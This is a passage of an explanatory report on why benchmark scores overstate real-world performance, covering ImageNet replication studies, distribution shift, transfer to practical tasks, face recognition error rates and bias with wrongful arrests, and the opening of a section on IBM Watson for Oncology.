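An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. Classifiers lose accuracy on new photographs because the new ones are often harder to recognise than the test photographs, or show objects from other angles and in other settings. In 2019, researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for classifiers, with new photographs, and models scored about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. Later work traced roughly two thirds of the drop to a bias in how the researchers had picked the new photographs. Accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points on pictures of household objects at unusual angles.

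Models that scored higher on ImageNet usually also scored higher on these new photographs. But when developers retrained models for practical tasks such as identifying crop diseases, most of the later gains on ImageNet brought little or no benefit.

### The contest and its human score

ImageNet contains more than 14 million photographs, which crowdworkers sorted into over 20,000 categories. From 2010, an annual contest used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training images. Its main metric was top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the system's five best guesses. Top-1 error considers only the first guess. The difference matters because each photograph has one label but may show several things. One labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a phone, so a system that guesses "desk" first and "computer mouse" second counts as wrong under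 top-1 but right under top-5.

According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired this part of the contest. AlexNet's win in 2012 led most of the field to switch to neural networks.

The human baseline, an error of 5.1%, came from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, reports that two annotators chose five categories for each image from a list of 1,000, with 13 example pictures beside each name. The first, whose score became the baseline, practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. The second practised on 100, labelled 258, and had an error of 12.0%. On the 204 images that both labelled, both were wrong on 2.4%. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had an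 error of 4.9% on the same 204. As with speech recognition, the human score depended on how much effort went into it.

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a neural network with an error of 4.94% and claimed the first victory over people on this test. The human error of 5.1% came from one well-practised annotator who labelled 1,500 images. On that many images, the difference is about two images, and the margin of error for the annotator's score is about 1.1 points either way, so the network tied with one person. The paper cautioned that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

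The annotator and the networks also made different kinds of errors. Much of the human error rate came from unfamiliarity with the categories. Of the annotator's 76 errors, 28 came from confusing similar animals (the list has more than 120 breeds of dog) and 18 from not realising that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet made 102 errors on the same images, including 22 on small or thin objects, 13 on photos with a filter, and about 6 on drawings, toys or statues. The annotator made no errors of these kinds.

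### Rebuilding the test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether classifiers' scores would hold on new photographs from the same source. They made a new version of ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 labelled images that most researchers had used to develop and compare their models.

The team followed the original procedure as closely as it could. They ran similar searches on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and kept only images from about the same years. They then showed crowdworkers grids of 48 candidates for a category, with its definition, and asked them to select the images that belonged. At least ten workers saw each image. The share who selected it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly it shows the category. The team mixed in some of the old images to measure their selection frequencies too, then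 chose ten new images per category with a similar spread of frequencies, 10,000 in all.

On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the best model's top-1 accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. They also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories, and accuracy there fell by 3 to 15 points.

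### Had researchers worn out the old test?

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score)

The drop in a model's accuracy from an old test to a new one has three parts. The first is overfitting to the old test, whose 50,000 images researchers had reused for almost a decade. It is the model's score on that test minus the accuracy it would have on unlimited photographs from the same source. The second is distribution shift, the difference between the model's accuracy on unlimited photographs from the old source and its accuracy on unlimited photographs from the new one. The third is chance, which can move the score on a new test of 10,000 images about one point either way.

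To separate reuse from shift, the team compared models of different ages. Later models had behind them more rounds of adjustment to the old images. If this had inflated their scores, accuracy on the new images would have levelled off while accuracy on the old ones kept rising. Instead, the results lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

ResNet-152, a widely used network, scored 78.3% on the old images. The line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on the new ones, close to its actual score of 67.0%. A model that improved from 70% to 80% on the old images would go from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new ones, a gain of 11.1 points. Later models gained slightly more on the new images than on the old. If repeated use of the old images had inflated later models' scores, those models would have gained less on the new images.

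The models also kept nearly the same order. ResNet-152 ranked 21st on both sets. The top model on the old images came third on the new ones, and the fourth-ranked model came first, but only 0.4 points had separated the two on the old images. These results don't rule out reuse altogether, because it could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, as Recht and colleagues concede.

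A simple model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration explains how scores can fall while the order holds. Suppose each image has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose each classifier has a skill s, and its chance of getting an image right rises smoothly as s exceeds the difficulty. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

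where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Harder photographs raise μ, which lowers every classifier's accuracy without changing which has more skill. With σ = 1, raising μ by 0.5 takes a classifier from 80% to about 69% and another from 70% to about 57%. These drops are close to the real ones. The weaker classifier loses more points although both face the same change, so a slope above 1 is not in itself evidence that later models cope better with change.

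### Harder photographs than intended

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were harder, so they built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates to test this. The table shows the change in average score relative to the old images, which had an average selection frequency of 71%.

| How the team chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
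| To match the old images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected each one | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected per category | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets came from Flickr, and the team had removed wrongly labelled images by hand. Yet accuracy varied by 14 points depending on which images were chosen, about the same as the gap between the best and worst neural networks that came after AlexNet. But even on the set in the first row, which was supposed to be as hard as the old one, accuracy fell by 11.8 points.

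Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found an explanation in how the photographs were matched. They compare the matching to sorting two piles of coins, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in a thousand. These have the same record as the trick coins, but on the next ten flips they will land heads only about half the time.

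Selection frequencies from ten workers are noisy in the same way. The old images had already passed a quality check, whereas the Flickr candidates were mostly poorer matches for their categories. A candidate that seven out of ten workers selected was therefore more likely to have reached that number by chance than an old image with the same result. Matching the two sets on selection frequency filled the new set with images that were less clear than their frequencies suggested.

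Engstrom and colleagues showed each image in both sets to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the first measurement had put the new ones slightly ahead. The team then calculated what accuracy would have been if the new images had been as clear as the old. Using the new measurements reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, and correcting for the noise that remained with 40 workers reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The slope of the line relating accuracy on the two sets fell to about 1.01, so a gain on the old images corresponded to about the same gain on the new ones.

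The new workers got better pay and had passed a reliability check, which could have affected the comparison. But the bias also appears in Recht and colleagues' own data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, which makes the measurement noisier, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

The correction explains most of the drop, but it doesn't make the classifiers any better, because they still got those photographs wrong. No crowd workers will have removed the unclear pictures from a user's own photographs.

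### Wrong labels

The old test set also contained more mistakes than its makers thought. In 2014 the organisers had found wrong labels on about 5 of the 1,500 images in their human test, or 0.3%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images and let them consult AI models' suggestions. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including 3.8% on images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. For example, a picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge, and one labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows an American sidewinder. A third of the images show objects from more than one category.

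The 2017 winner had a top-5 error of 2.25%. If the contest's hidden test images had a similar share of wrong labels, the winner must have included the wrong label among its five guesses on nearly 10% of the images. It could have guessed the right answer as well, but an error that low still partly measures how well a system predicts the labellers' choices.

Volkov and colleagues' results are consistent with this. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, scored 91.3% with the old labels and 91.4% with the new ones. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, went from 72.5% to 77.6%. On the 2,763 images that show only one category and whose new label contradicts the old one, GPT-5.4 scored 46% and EVA-02 scored 36%. EVA-02 may have learned some of the labellers' mistakes from its training images. The suggestions could also have biased the annotators towards answers that general-purpose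 models tend to give, a risk that Volkov and colleagues acknowledge.

The newer test sets also contain wrong labels. The same team estimates that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels in Recht and colleagues' set are wrong.

### Unusual angles and unfamiliar homes

The rebuilt test set came from Flickr, as the old one did. People who post photographs there want others to see them, so they tend to show a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs are common. A classifier can use the usual angle and background as shortcuts to recognize it.

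*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) removed these regularities by having people take new photographs. Crowdworkers received the name of an object but no picture, so that they would not look for a particular version of it. The team randomly assigned each photograph one of four rooms as a background, one of three viewpoints and one of fifty rotations, and an animation on the worker's phone showed how to turn the object. The team kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs that 5,982 workers submitted. It rejected almost a quarter of the submissions because they were photographs of a screen, which models recognise too easily.

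Six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet across the 113 categories that the two datasets share. Accuracy on ObjectNet rose with each generation of models, but the gap stayed wide. Most objects in ObjectNet's photographs were centred with little in front of them, which should have made them easier to recognise. But some were photographed from angles that are hard for people too, and ObjectNet covers only indoor objects that a person can safely move.

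*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, found that accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points when the classifier saw only the part of the picture containing the object, which left a gap of at least 15 points. This suggests that other things in the frame caused about half of the drop or more. A phone photo of a kitchen shelf also contains other things, so the uncropped result is more relevant for many uses.

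In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested publicly available recognition systems on photographs of household items from around the world. The systems were less accurate on items from poorer countries, partly because some items, such as dish soap, look different there, and partly because items appear in different settings, as when a toothbrush is photographed outside a bathroom.

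*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in real applications, such as wildlife cameras in new locations or satellite images from later years. In one, a model that detects tumours in tissue images was about 93% accurate on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and about 70% accurate on images from another hospital. Training methods designed to handle such differences generally did no better than ordinary training.

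### Equal scores, different behaviour

In all these tests, a higher score on ImageNet usually meant a higher score elsewhere. This is less help in choosing between models with the same ImageNet score. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. The copies had almost identical accuracy on the ordinary test, but their scores varied much more on some kinds of damaged photograph, such as heavily pixelated ones.

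The paper calls this underspecification: the training data and the test do not determine which of many equally good models a developer gets. One model might rely more on an object's outline and another on its texture. Both work on ordinary photographs, but pixelation destroys fine texture before outlines. The same gap in testing can hide a shortcut in a medical system, such as recognising which hospital took a chest X-ray. A larger test set of the same kind would not help, because the models differ only on inputs the test lacks. Developers have to test for the particular changes they expect in use.

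### Six practical tasks

Companies that want to classify their own images usually take an ImageNet model and train it further on their own labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. This could recover some of the accuracy lost to distribution shift. It also raises the question of whether a model with a higher ImageNet score is a better starting point.

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took 19 models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% and fine-tuned them on six datasets that specialists had built for practical purposes. The table shows how much the score on each task rose, on average, for every 10-point increase in ImageNet accuracy. It covers only models above 70% on ImageNet and puts all the metrics on a scale from 0 to 100.

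| Task | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals in wildlife cameras | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma, a skin cancer | 0.5 |
| Identifying diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grading eye damage from diabetes | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | 0.0 |

Even the two largest gains are uncertain, because individual models were scattered widely around the trend. The relationship with ImageNet looked strong when Fang and colleagues included the weaker models, so early progress on ImageNet had carried over to these tasks, but much of the later progress had not.

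Better ImageNet models had little room to improve on the satellite images, because most of the models were already over 99% accurate. There was more room on the eye scans. Specialists grade the damage in these scans from 0 to 4, and the metric, quadratic weighted kappa, measures agreement with their grades. A score of 1 is perfect, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. The winner of a public contest on this data scored 0.936. Fang and colleagues improved their own models by at least 0.03 with larger images, extra training data and more augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. Using a better ImageNet model did not add to these gains. After the changes, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the larger ResNet-152 scored 0.890.

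The winner of a contest to identify cassava leaf diseases reported 89.5% accuracy for EfficientNet, 89.4% for MobileNet (a small network designed for phones) and 88.8% for a vision transformer (a newer type of model). MobileNet would have been the sensible choice for an app that has to run on a cheap phone.

An earlier study by Kornblith and other researchers found that better ImageNet models did consistently better on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues found that all 12 consisted of images from the web, like ImageNet. They think this explains why their own results differed, and they rule out the number of categories and the amount of training data as explanations. Their six datasets are still tests with fixed answers and don't measure whether a farmer saved a crop. They also don't measure whether a model would work as well on photos from a camera in a new forest, since the wildlife test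 used only locations that also appeared in training.

### What image-text models changed

Until about 2021, most of the leading classifiers learned from photographs with one label each. CLIP, which OpenAI released that year, learned from 400 million images and the text that appeared with them online. It learned to pick out the right text for each image from a large batch. To classify a photograph, a user writes a description for each category, such as "a photo of a teapot", and CLIP chooses the one that fits best. It can do this without training on ImageNet.

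OpenAI compared a version of CLIP with ResNet-101, an ordinary classifier with the same 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 scored 32.6%. ImageNet accuracy alone could no longer predict accuracy on other photographs, because the two models had learned from such different data. The comparison also suggests that much of the older models' trouble with odd angles came from their training data.

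The benefit was smaller on practical tasks. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of CLIP on their six datasets, and one of the larger versions beat all their earlier models on four. When they compared networks that differed only in their original training data, CLIP's data helped with the wildlife cameras, the proteins and the cassava leaves. The first two were also the tasks on which a better ImageNet model had helped most. They suspect that training on huge numbers of web images mainly improves results on other web images. Eye scans and microscope slides are scarce online, so even a model trained on most of the web's images may have been trained on few of them.

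In 2026, Volkov and colleagues marked the images in which an object appears only as a toy, a drawing or some other imitation, which GoogLeNet had struggled with in 2014. Some recent models still do worse on them. Compared with all images that show a single category, accuracy on these was 7 to 10 points lower for DINOv3 and EfficientNetV2, two recent models without language training. It was about 4 points lower for image-text models similar to CLIP, and 1 to 2 points lower for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4. There were only 410 such images, so differences of a point or two mean little.

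Models also still lose accuracy when a picture is reframed. The team cropped 38,628 regions from images, each containing one labelled object and as much of its surroundings as would fit without including another. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole images to 77.8% on these crops, and the other models tested lost between 10 and 13 points. Whole images are easier partly because the new scoring accepts any object in the picture as a right answer, while each crop has only one right answer.

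## Why did near-perfect face recognition scores not prevent false matches?

In the best-known test of face recognition, systems judged whether two photographs showed the same person. By the mid-2010s the best systems were right more than 99% of the time. Police usually have the harder task of finding out who in a database of thousands or millions of people a face belongs to. An error too rare to show up in the test can occur in nearly every search of a large database. Error rates also differed greatly between groups of people, which an average score did not show.

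Police decisions were part of the problem, along with software errors. British police went back to a setting they knew produced more false matches, and American police arrested people who lived hundreds of miles from the crime.

### Comparing two faces and searching for one

Face recognition programs do two jobs. Verification checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a border gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. Identification searches a database of faces for one person.

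Both jobs start with a neural network, trained on labelled photographs of other people, that turns each face into a list of numbers. The program compares two lists, gives the pair a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold chosen by the operator. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the program wrongly accepts. A higher threshold means fewer false matches but more missed true matches. Each vendor has its own scale for the score, so an "85% match" does not mean an 85% chance that the program has found the right person.

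A search can return every face above a similarity threshold or a fixed number of the most similar faces. A detective who asks for the 50 closest faces will get 50 even if the suspect is not in the database. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a NIST study by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), points out that the outcome then depends on the person who reviews the list. It cites evidence that people do this poorly, though some are much better at it than others.

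### What 6,000 pairs can measure

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts released the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset in 2007. It consists of news photographs of public figures, most of them white and male. Its standard test has 6,000 pairs of photographs, half showing the same person and half showing two different people, so a system that scores 99.5% makes 30 mistakes.

Only the 3,000 different-person pairs can produce false matches. If a system's false match rate is f, its chance of getting all 3,000 right is (1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 74% for a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 5% for a rate of 1 in 1,000. Even a perfect score therefore rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000, and can't be used to distinguish a system that errs once in 10,000 pairs from one that errs once in 10 million.

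The pairs were also fairly easy because the test's makers chose the two people at random, and two random people often differ in age, sex or race. Grother and colleagues describe a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which false matches were about 100 times as common when researchers paired people of the same age, sex and race. A large database contains many people of about the same age and the same sex and race as a suspect.

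### From one pair to 1.6 million mugshots

For its own identification test, NIST used a database of 1.6 million FBI mugshots. If a program compared a suspect's photograph with each mugshot, a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 1,600 wrong faces per search. A perfect score on Labeled Faces in the Wild barely rules out a rate that high. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, each search would produce 16 wrong faces.

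If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search of N faces returns at least one wrong person is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

To keep the chance of a false match at 10% when searching 1.6 million faces, the false match rate per comparison would have to be about 1 in 15 million. Confirming such a low rate would take about 45 million comparisons between pairs of photos of different people without an error.

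Real searches do not always follow this formula. A search program can use the whole database to adjust its scores, and Grother and colleagues found that some developers' programs had about the same false positive rate as the database grew. The formula shows why a verification score predicts search errors poorly, but a buyer needs a separate test of searches to find out how many errors to expect.

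### Differences between groups

Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots, visa and immigration portraits, and pictures taken at border crossings. None came from the internet or surveillance video.

False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates, which measure how often the software fails to match two photos of the same person, usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the immigration portraits, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. In American mugshots, they were most common for American Indians. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

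Several algorithms developed in China reversed part of this pattern and had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes, but the result suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters, much as the mix of voices seemed to matter for the speech recognition services that made more errors for Black speakers.

Better photographs would not remove the gap in false positives, because it appeared even in the high-quality portraits. Image quality did have a large effect on false negatives. Black people had the lowest false negative rates in mugshots, which police take under standard lighting, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates in the lower-quality border photographs.

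An average can hide a gap of this size. If nine of ten equally large groups have a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and the tenth has a rate of 1 in 1,000, the average is about 1 in 9,000, so the system is right on about 99.99% of different-person pairs. The tenth group still has 100 times as many false matches as each of the others.

Some research methods also hide the gap in false positives between groups. Most systems in use apply one threshold to everybody, but Grother and colleagues complain that most academic studies compare groups at the same false positive rate, which means using a different threshold for each group. That removes the gap from the results, although people who use the system will still encounter it.

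### Gender Shades

Gender Shades (2018), the study people most often cite on this subject, tested how well programs guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's, not how well they recognize whose face it is. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that three commercial programs were wrong on up to about a third of darker-skinned women and on less than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

A program that guesses gender sorts a single photograph into categories its developers fixed in advance, whereas a recognition program compares two photographs, usually of people it has never processed before. A program could guess a woman's gender wrongly and still match two photographs of her correctly. Grother and colleagues note that people had widely cited Gender Shades and a similar study against face recognition, and say that NIST wanted partly to measure whether recognition had a comparable problem. It did,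 but the largest differences between demographic groups were in false matches, which a test of gender classification cannot measure.

### The industry's reply

McLaughlin and Castro (2020), in *The Critics Were Wrong*, a paper from a technology policy think tank, replied that NIST accepts algorithms from anyone, including small research groups, so its overall findings are a poor guide to the best products. They also argued that one error rate can be several times another even when both are tiny. One leading algorithm failed to recognise Somalis four times as often as Salvadorans, but its error rate for Somalis was only 0.63%.

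NIST's results support part of this reply. Some developers submitted search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups, and NIST says the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

McLaughlin and Castro looked at how 17 of the most accurate algorithms performed at verification, with thresholds that gave white men a false positive rate of 0.01%. More than half had rates of 0.03% or lower for Black men, Asian men and white women. That is still up to three times the rate for white men, and the comparison leaves out Black and Asian women. A difference of 0.02 percentage points hardly matters to someone unlocking a phone, but in a search of 1.6 million faces by repeated verification, it would mean 480 false matches instead of 160.

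McLaughlin and Castro also estimated how a top search algorithm would perform in San Diego, where police made about 25,000 searches of 1.8 million mugshots in 2018. They assumed that half the people searched for were in the database, that the photographs were as good as NIST's, and that police set the threshold to allow one false positive per 1,000 searches for people who were not there. Under those assumptions, the algorithm would produce 13 false positives and miss 33 people in a year. That would be a good result, but it depends on police using that threshold and photographs of that quality. San Diego's police did not track how their searches turned out, so nobody can compare the estimate with the actual results.

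Buyers can now check a developer's claim of equal performance in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a table of verification algorithms updated in March 2025. It compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, at a threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. For each algorithm, it lists the lowest and highest false match rates among 50 groups (five regions, five age groups and two sexes) and the ratio between them, which should be close to 1 if performance is equal. It also lists false negative rates, so readers can look at the most accurate algorithms first. But NIST warns that the results apply to searches only if the program searches by repeated verification, so police also need a test of the search itself.

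### A test of Britain's police database

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs, and they make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an official test. The searches use an algorithm from the German company Cognitec.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the test. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, reused a dataset from a 2022 test of a different algorithm. The dataset has photographs of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs, which are split about equally between Asian, Black and white people and between men and women. In the 3,513 searches where the volunteer was in the database, the algorithm ranked the right face first 3,510 times (99.9%).

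The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photographs it had left out, so any face that scored above the threshold was a false positive. The table shows the results at five thresholds.

| Threshold | Found the right person | Returned a wrong face: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
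| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The same algorithm can rank the right person first almost every time and still return many wrong faces when that person is not in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people. That ratio is imprecise, because the 0.04% rate for white people has a margin of error as large as the rate itself, and the 9.9% rate for Black women comes from 60 volunteers. But the difference between the groups is statistically significant, and it also appears at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.70.

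Real searches are probably harder than the test. The volunteers' photographs were sharp head-and-shoulders pictures, while police often search with frames from security cameras. The police database is also about 100 times as large as the test database. By the formula for repeated verification, the false positive rate would rise from 2.7% with 180,000 faces to more than 90% with 19 million. This rough estimate is probably too high, since the software may adjust for the size of the database and some faces produce more false matches than others.

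The people at risk are those whose photographs are in the database, since a false match can make one of them a suspect. The laboratory estimated whose faces would wrongly rank first if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Asian and Black people would make up about 18% of the people searched for but, at a threshold of 0.70, 56% of those wrongly ranked first, partly because two thirds of the test database was Asian or Black.

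The laboratory also tested the government's chosen replacement, an algorithm from the French company Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test says the algorithm has settings that combine high accuracy with no significant difference between groups. This supports the industry's claim that good algorithms can largely avoid the problem, but it does not help people whose photographs police search with the older algorithm.

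### The threshold that police chose

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

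That fall is much larger than the laboratory's test would suggest. Even at 0.90, the strictest setting in the test's table, the algorithm found the right person in 91.9% of searches. Either many of the possible matches that police lost were wrong, or poor photographs had given correct matches low scores. The first explanation would weaken the case for going back and the second would strengthen it, but choosing between them would require records of which matches turned out to be right.

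The Home Office refused to tell the reporters which threshold it uses now. Its summary says that when a person is in the database, the algorithm at its operational setting finds them more than 99% of the time. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of around 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until late 2025.

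Live face recognition in London has a much better record. The Metropolitan Police uses cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist of thousands of people instead of a database of millions. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and the alerts led to 962 arrests. At a threshold of 0.6, the system falsely matched three in every million faces. The software came from NEC, so this threshold can't be compared with Cognitec's.

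Even this system's results depend on its threshold. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reports that in the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 study of the system, false positives became more common at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, with a statistically significant excess among Black people. If an operator lowered the threshold slightly to get more alerts, the difference between groups would therefore return.

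Even a rare error can have consequences for the person misidentified. In February 2024 the cameras confused Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works against knife crime, with his brother, and police held him for 30 minutes (Ball, 2026, *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*). Thompson and the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the force's policy in court. The High Court ruled for the police in April 2026, but the judges had heard no developed argument about discrimination (Computer Weekly, *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*). In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police, partly because the force had not done enough to guard against racial or gender bias.

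### From a match to an arrest

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has identified at least 15 people whom US police arrested after false matches since 2019, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). This count includes only cases that came to light. Calculating an error rate would require the number of searches police made.

One of the 15 is Jalil Richardson. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car in a parking lot and later learned it was stolen. Investigators searched with an image from a security camera, and the software returned Richardson as an "85 percent match". He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work when the thief sold the car. Police arrested him anyway, and he spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. He says he lost his job, his house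 and custody of two of his children.

The sheriff's office said it was wrong to assume that face recognition had decided the case. The only other step that Reason could identify was a photo line-up, which investigators showed to the witness and his brother. The ACLU argues that a line-up does not independently confirm the software's match. When the match is false, the software has picked an innocent person because he looks like the criminal, and police then surround his photograph with people who look like him, not like the criminal. The innocent person is therefore likely to be the closest match to the witness's memory. If this is right, the line-up mostly repeats the software's error and adds little independent evidence.

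Other cases show the same failure to check. Angela Lipps, of Tennessee, spent months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that the officer appears to have relied on the match and on comparing her social media pictures and driving licence photograph with the suspect. Her bank records showed that she was buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

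Officers can also arrest the wrong person when the software identifies a face correctly. WUSF's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a supermarket manager whom Jacksonville deputies accused of trying to entice a child online. The offender had impersonated the manager by sending an undercover officer photographs of him taken from the internet, and face recognition correctly identified the man in them. No improvement in the algorithm or its threshold would have prevented this arrest.

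Many police forces have rules against relying on a match alone. According to the complaint in a Kentucky lawsuit, Florence police policy allows face recognition only as a source of leads, but a detective allegedly had Alain Vizcay Osorio arrested for cheque fraud based on a match. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling does not decide whether the detective is liable.

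The Home Office relies on a similar safeguard. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both compare the faces by eye, and police must look for other evidence before they act. In January 2026, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, and held him for nearly 10 hours. Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* reports that officers had compared the images by eye after the software's match. Choudhury says the suspect looked about ten years younger and had no beard. A visual check is a weak safeguard against this kind of error because the software has already picked a face that resembles the suspect's.

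In Britain, the requirement for other evidence did not always work either. In its November 2026 statement *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the police inspectorate HMICFRS said that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. A match does not count as legal evidence of identification, but about a third of the 779 police database users in a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The survey reached only 13% of eligible users, so the share among all users could be quite different.

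The same article says that police now make more than 300,000 searches a year, but that forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance. They also have no count of the people they questioned because of a false match. There is therefore no figure from police use to compare with the algorithm's 99.9% score for ranking the right face first.

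## What went wrong with IBM Watson for Oncology?

IBM sold Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, without evidence that its advice helped patients. It shared a name with the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but doctors had trained it on invented patients, sometimes only about a hundred for a type of cancer. The main published evidence for it was its rate of agreement with a hospital's own specialists, which ranged from above 90% to below 60%, depending on the cancer and the hospital. The best-known high figure depended on counting matches generously.

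### The quiz system

Watson beat two *Jeopardy!* champions on 14 January 2011, in a match that aired a month later. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project at IBM, describes the win as the result of almost four years' work. Players buzz in to answer a clue and lose money if they are wrong, so they have to judge how likely they are to be right.

Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, explain how the system handled a clue such as "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974":

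1. It analysed the clue to work out what kind of answer was wanted.
2. It searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, and extracted several hundred candidate answers, including "Nixon" and "Ford".
3. A quick filter reduced these to about 100.
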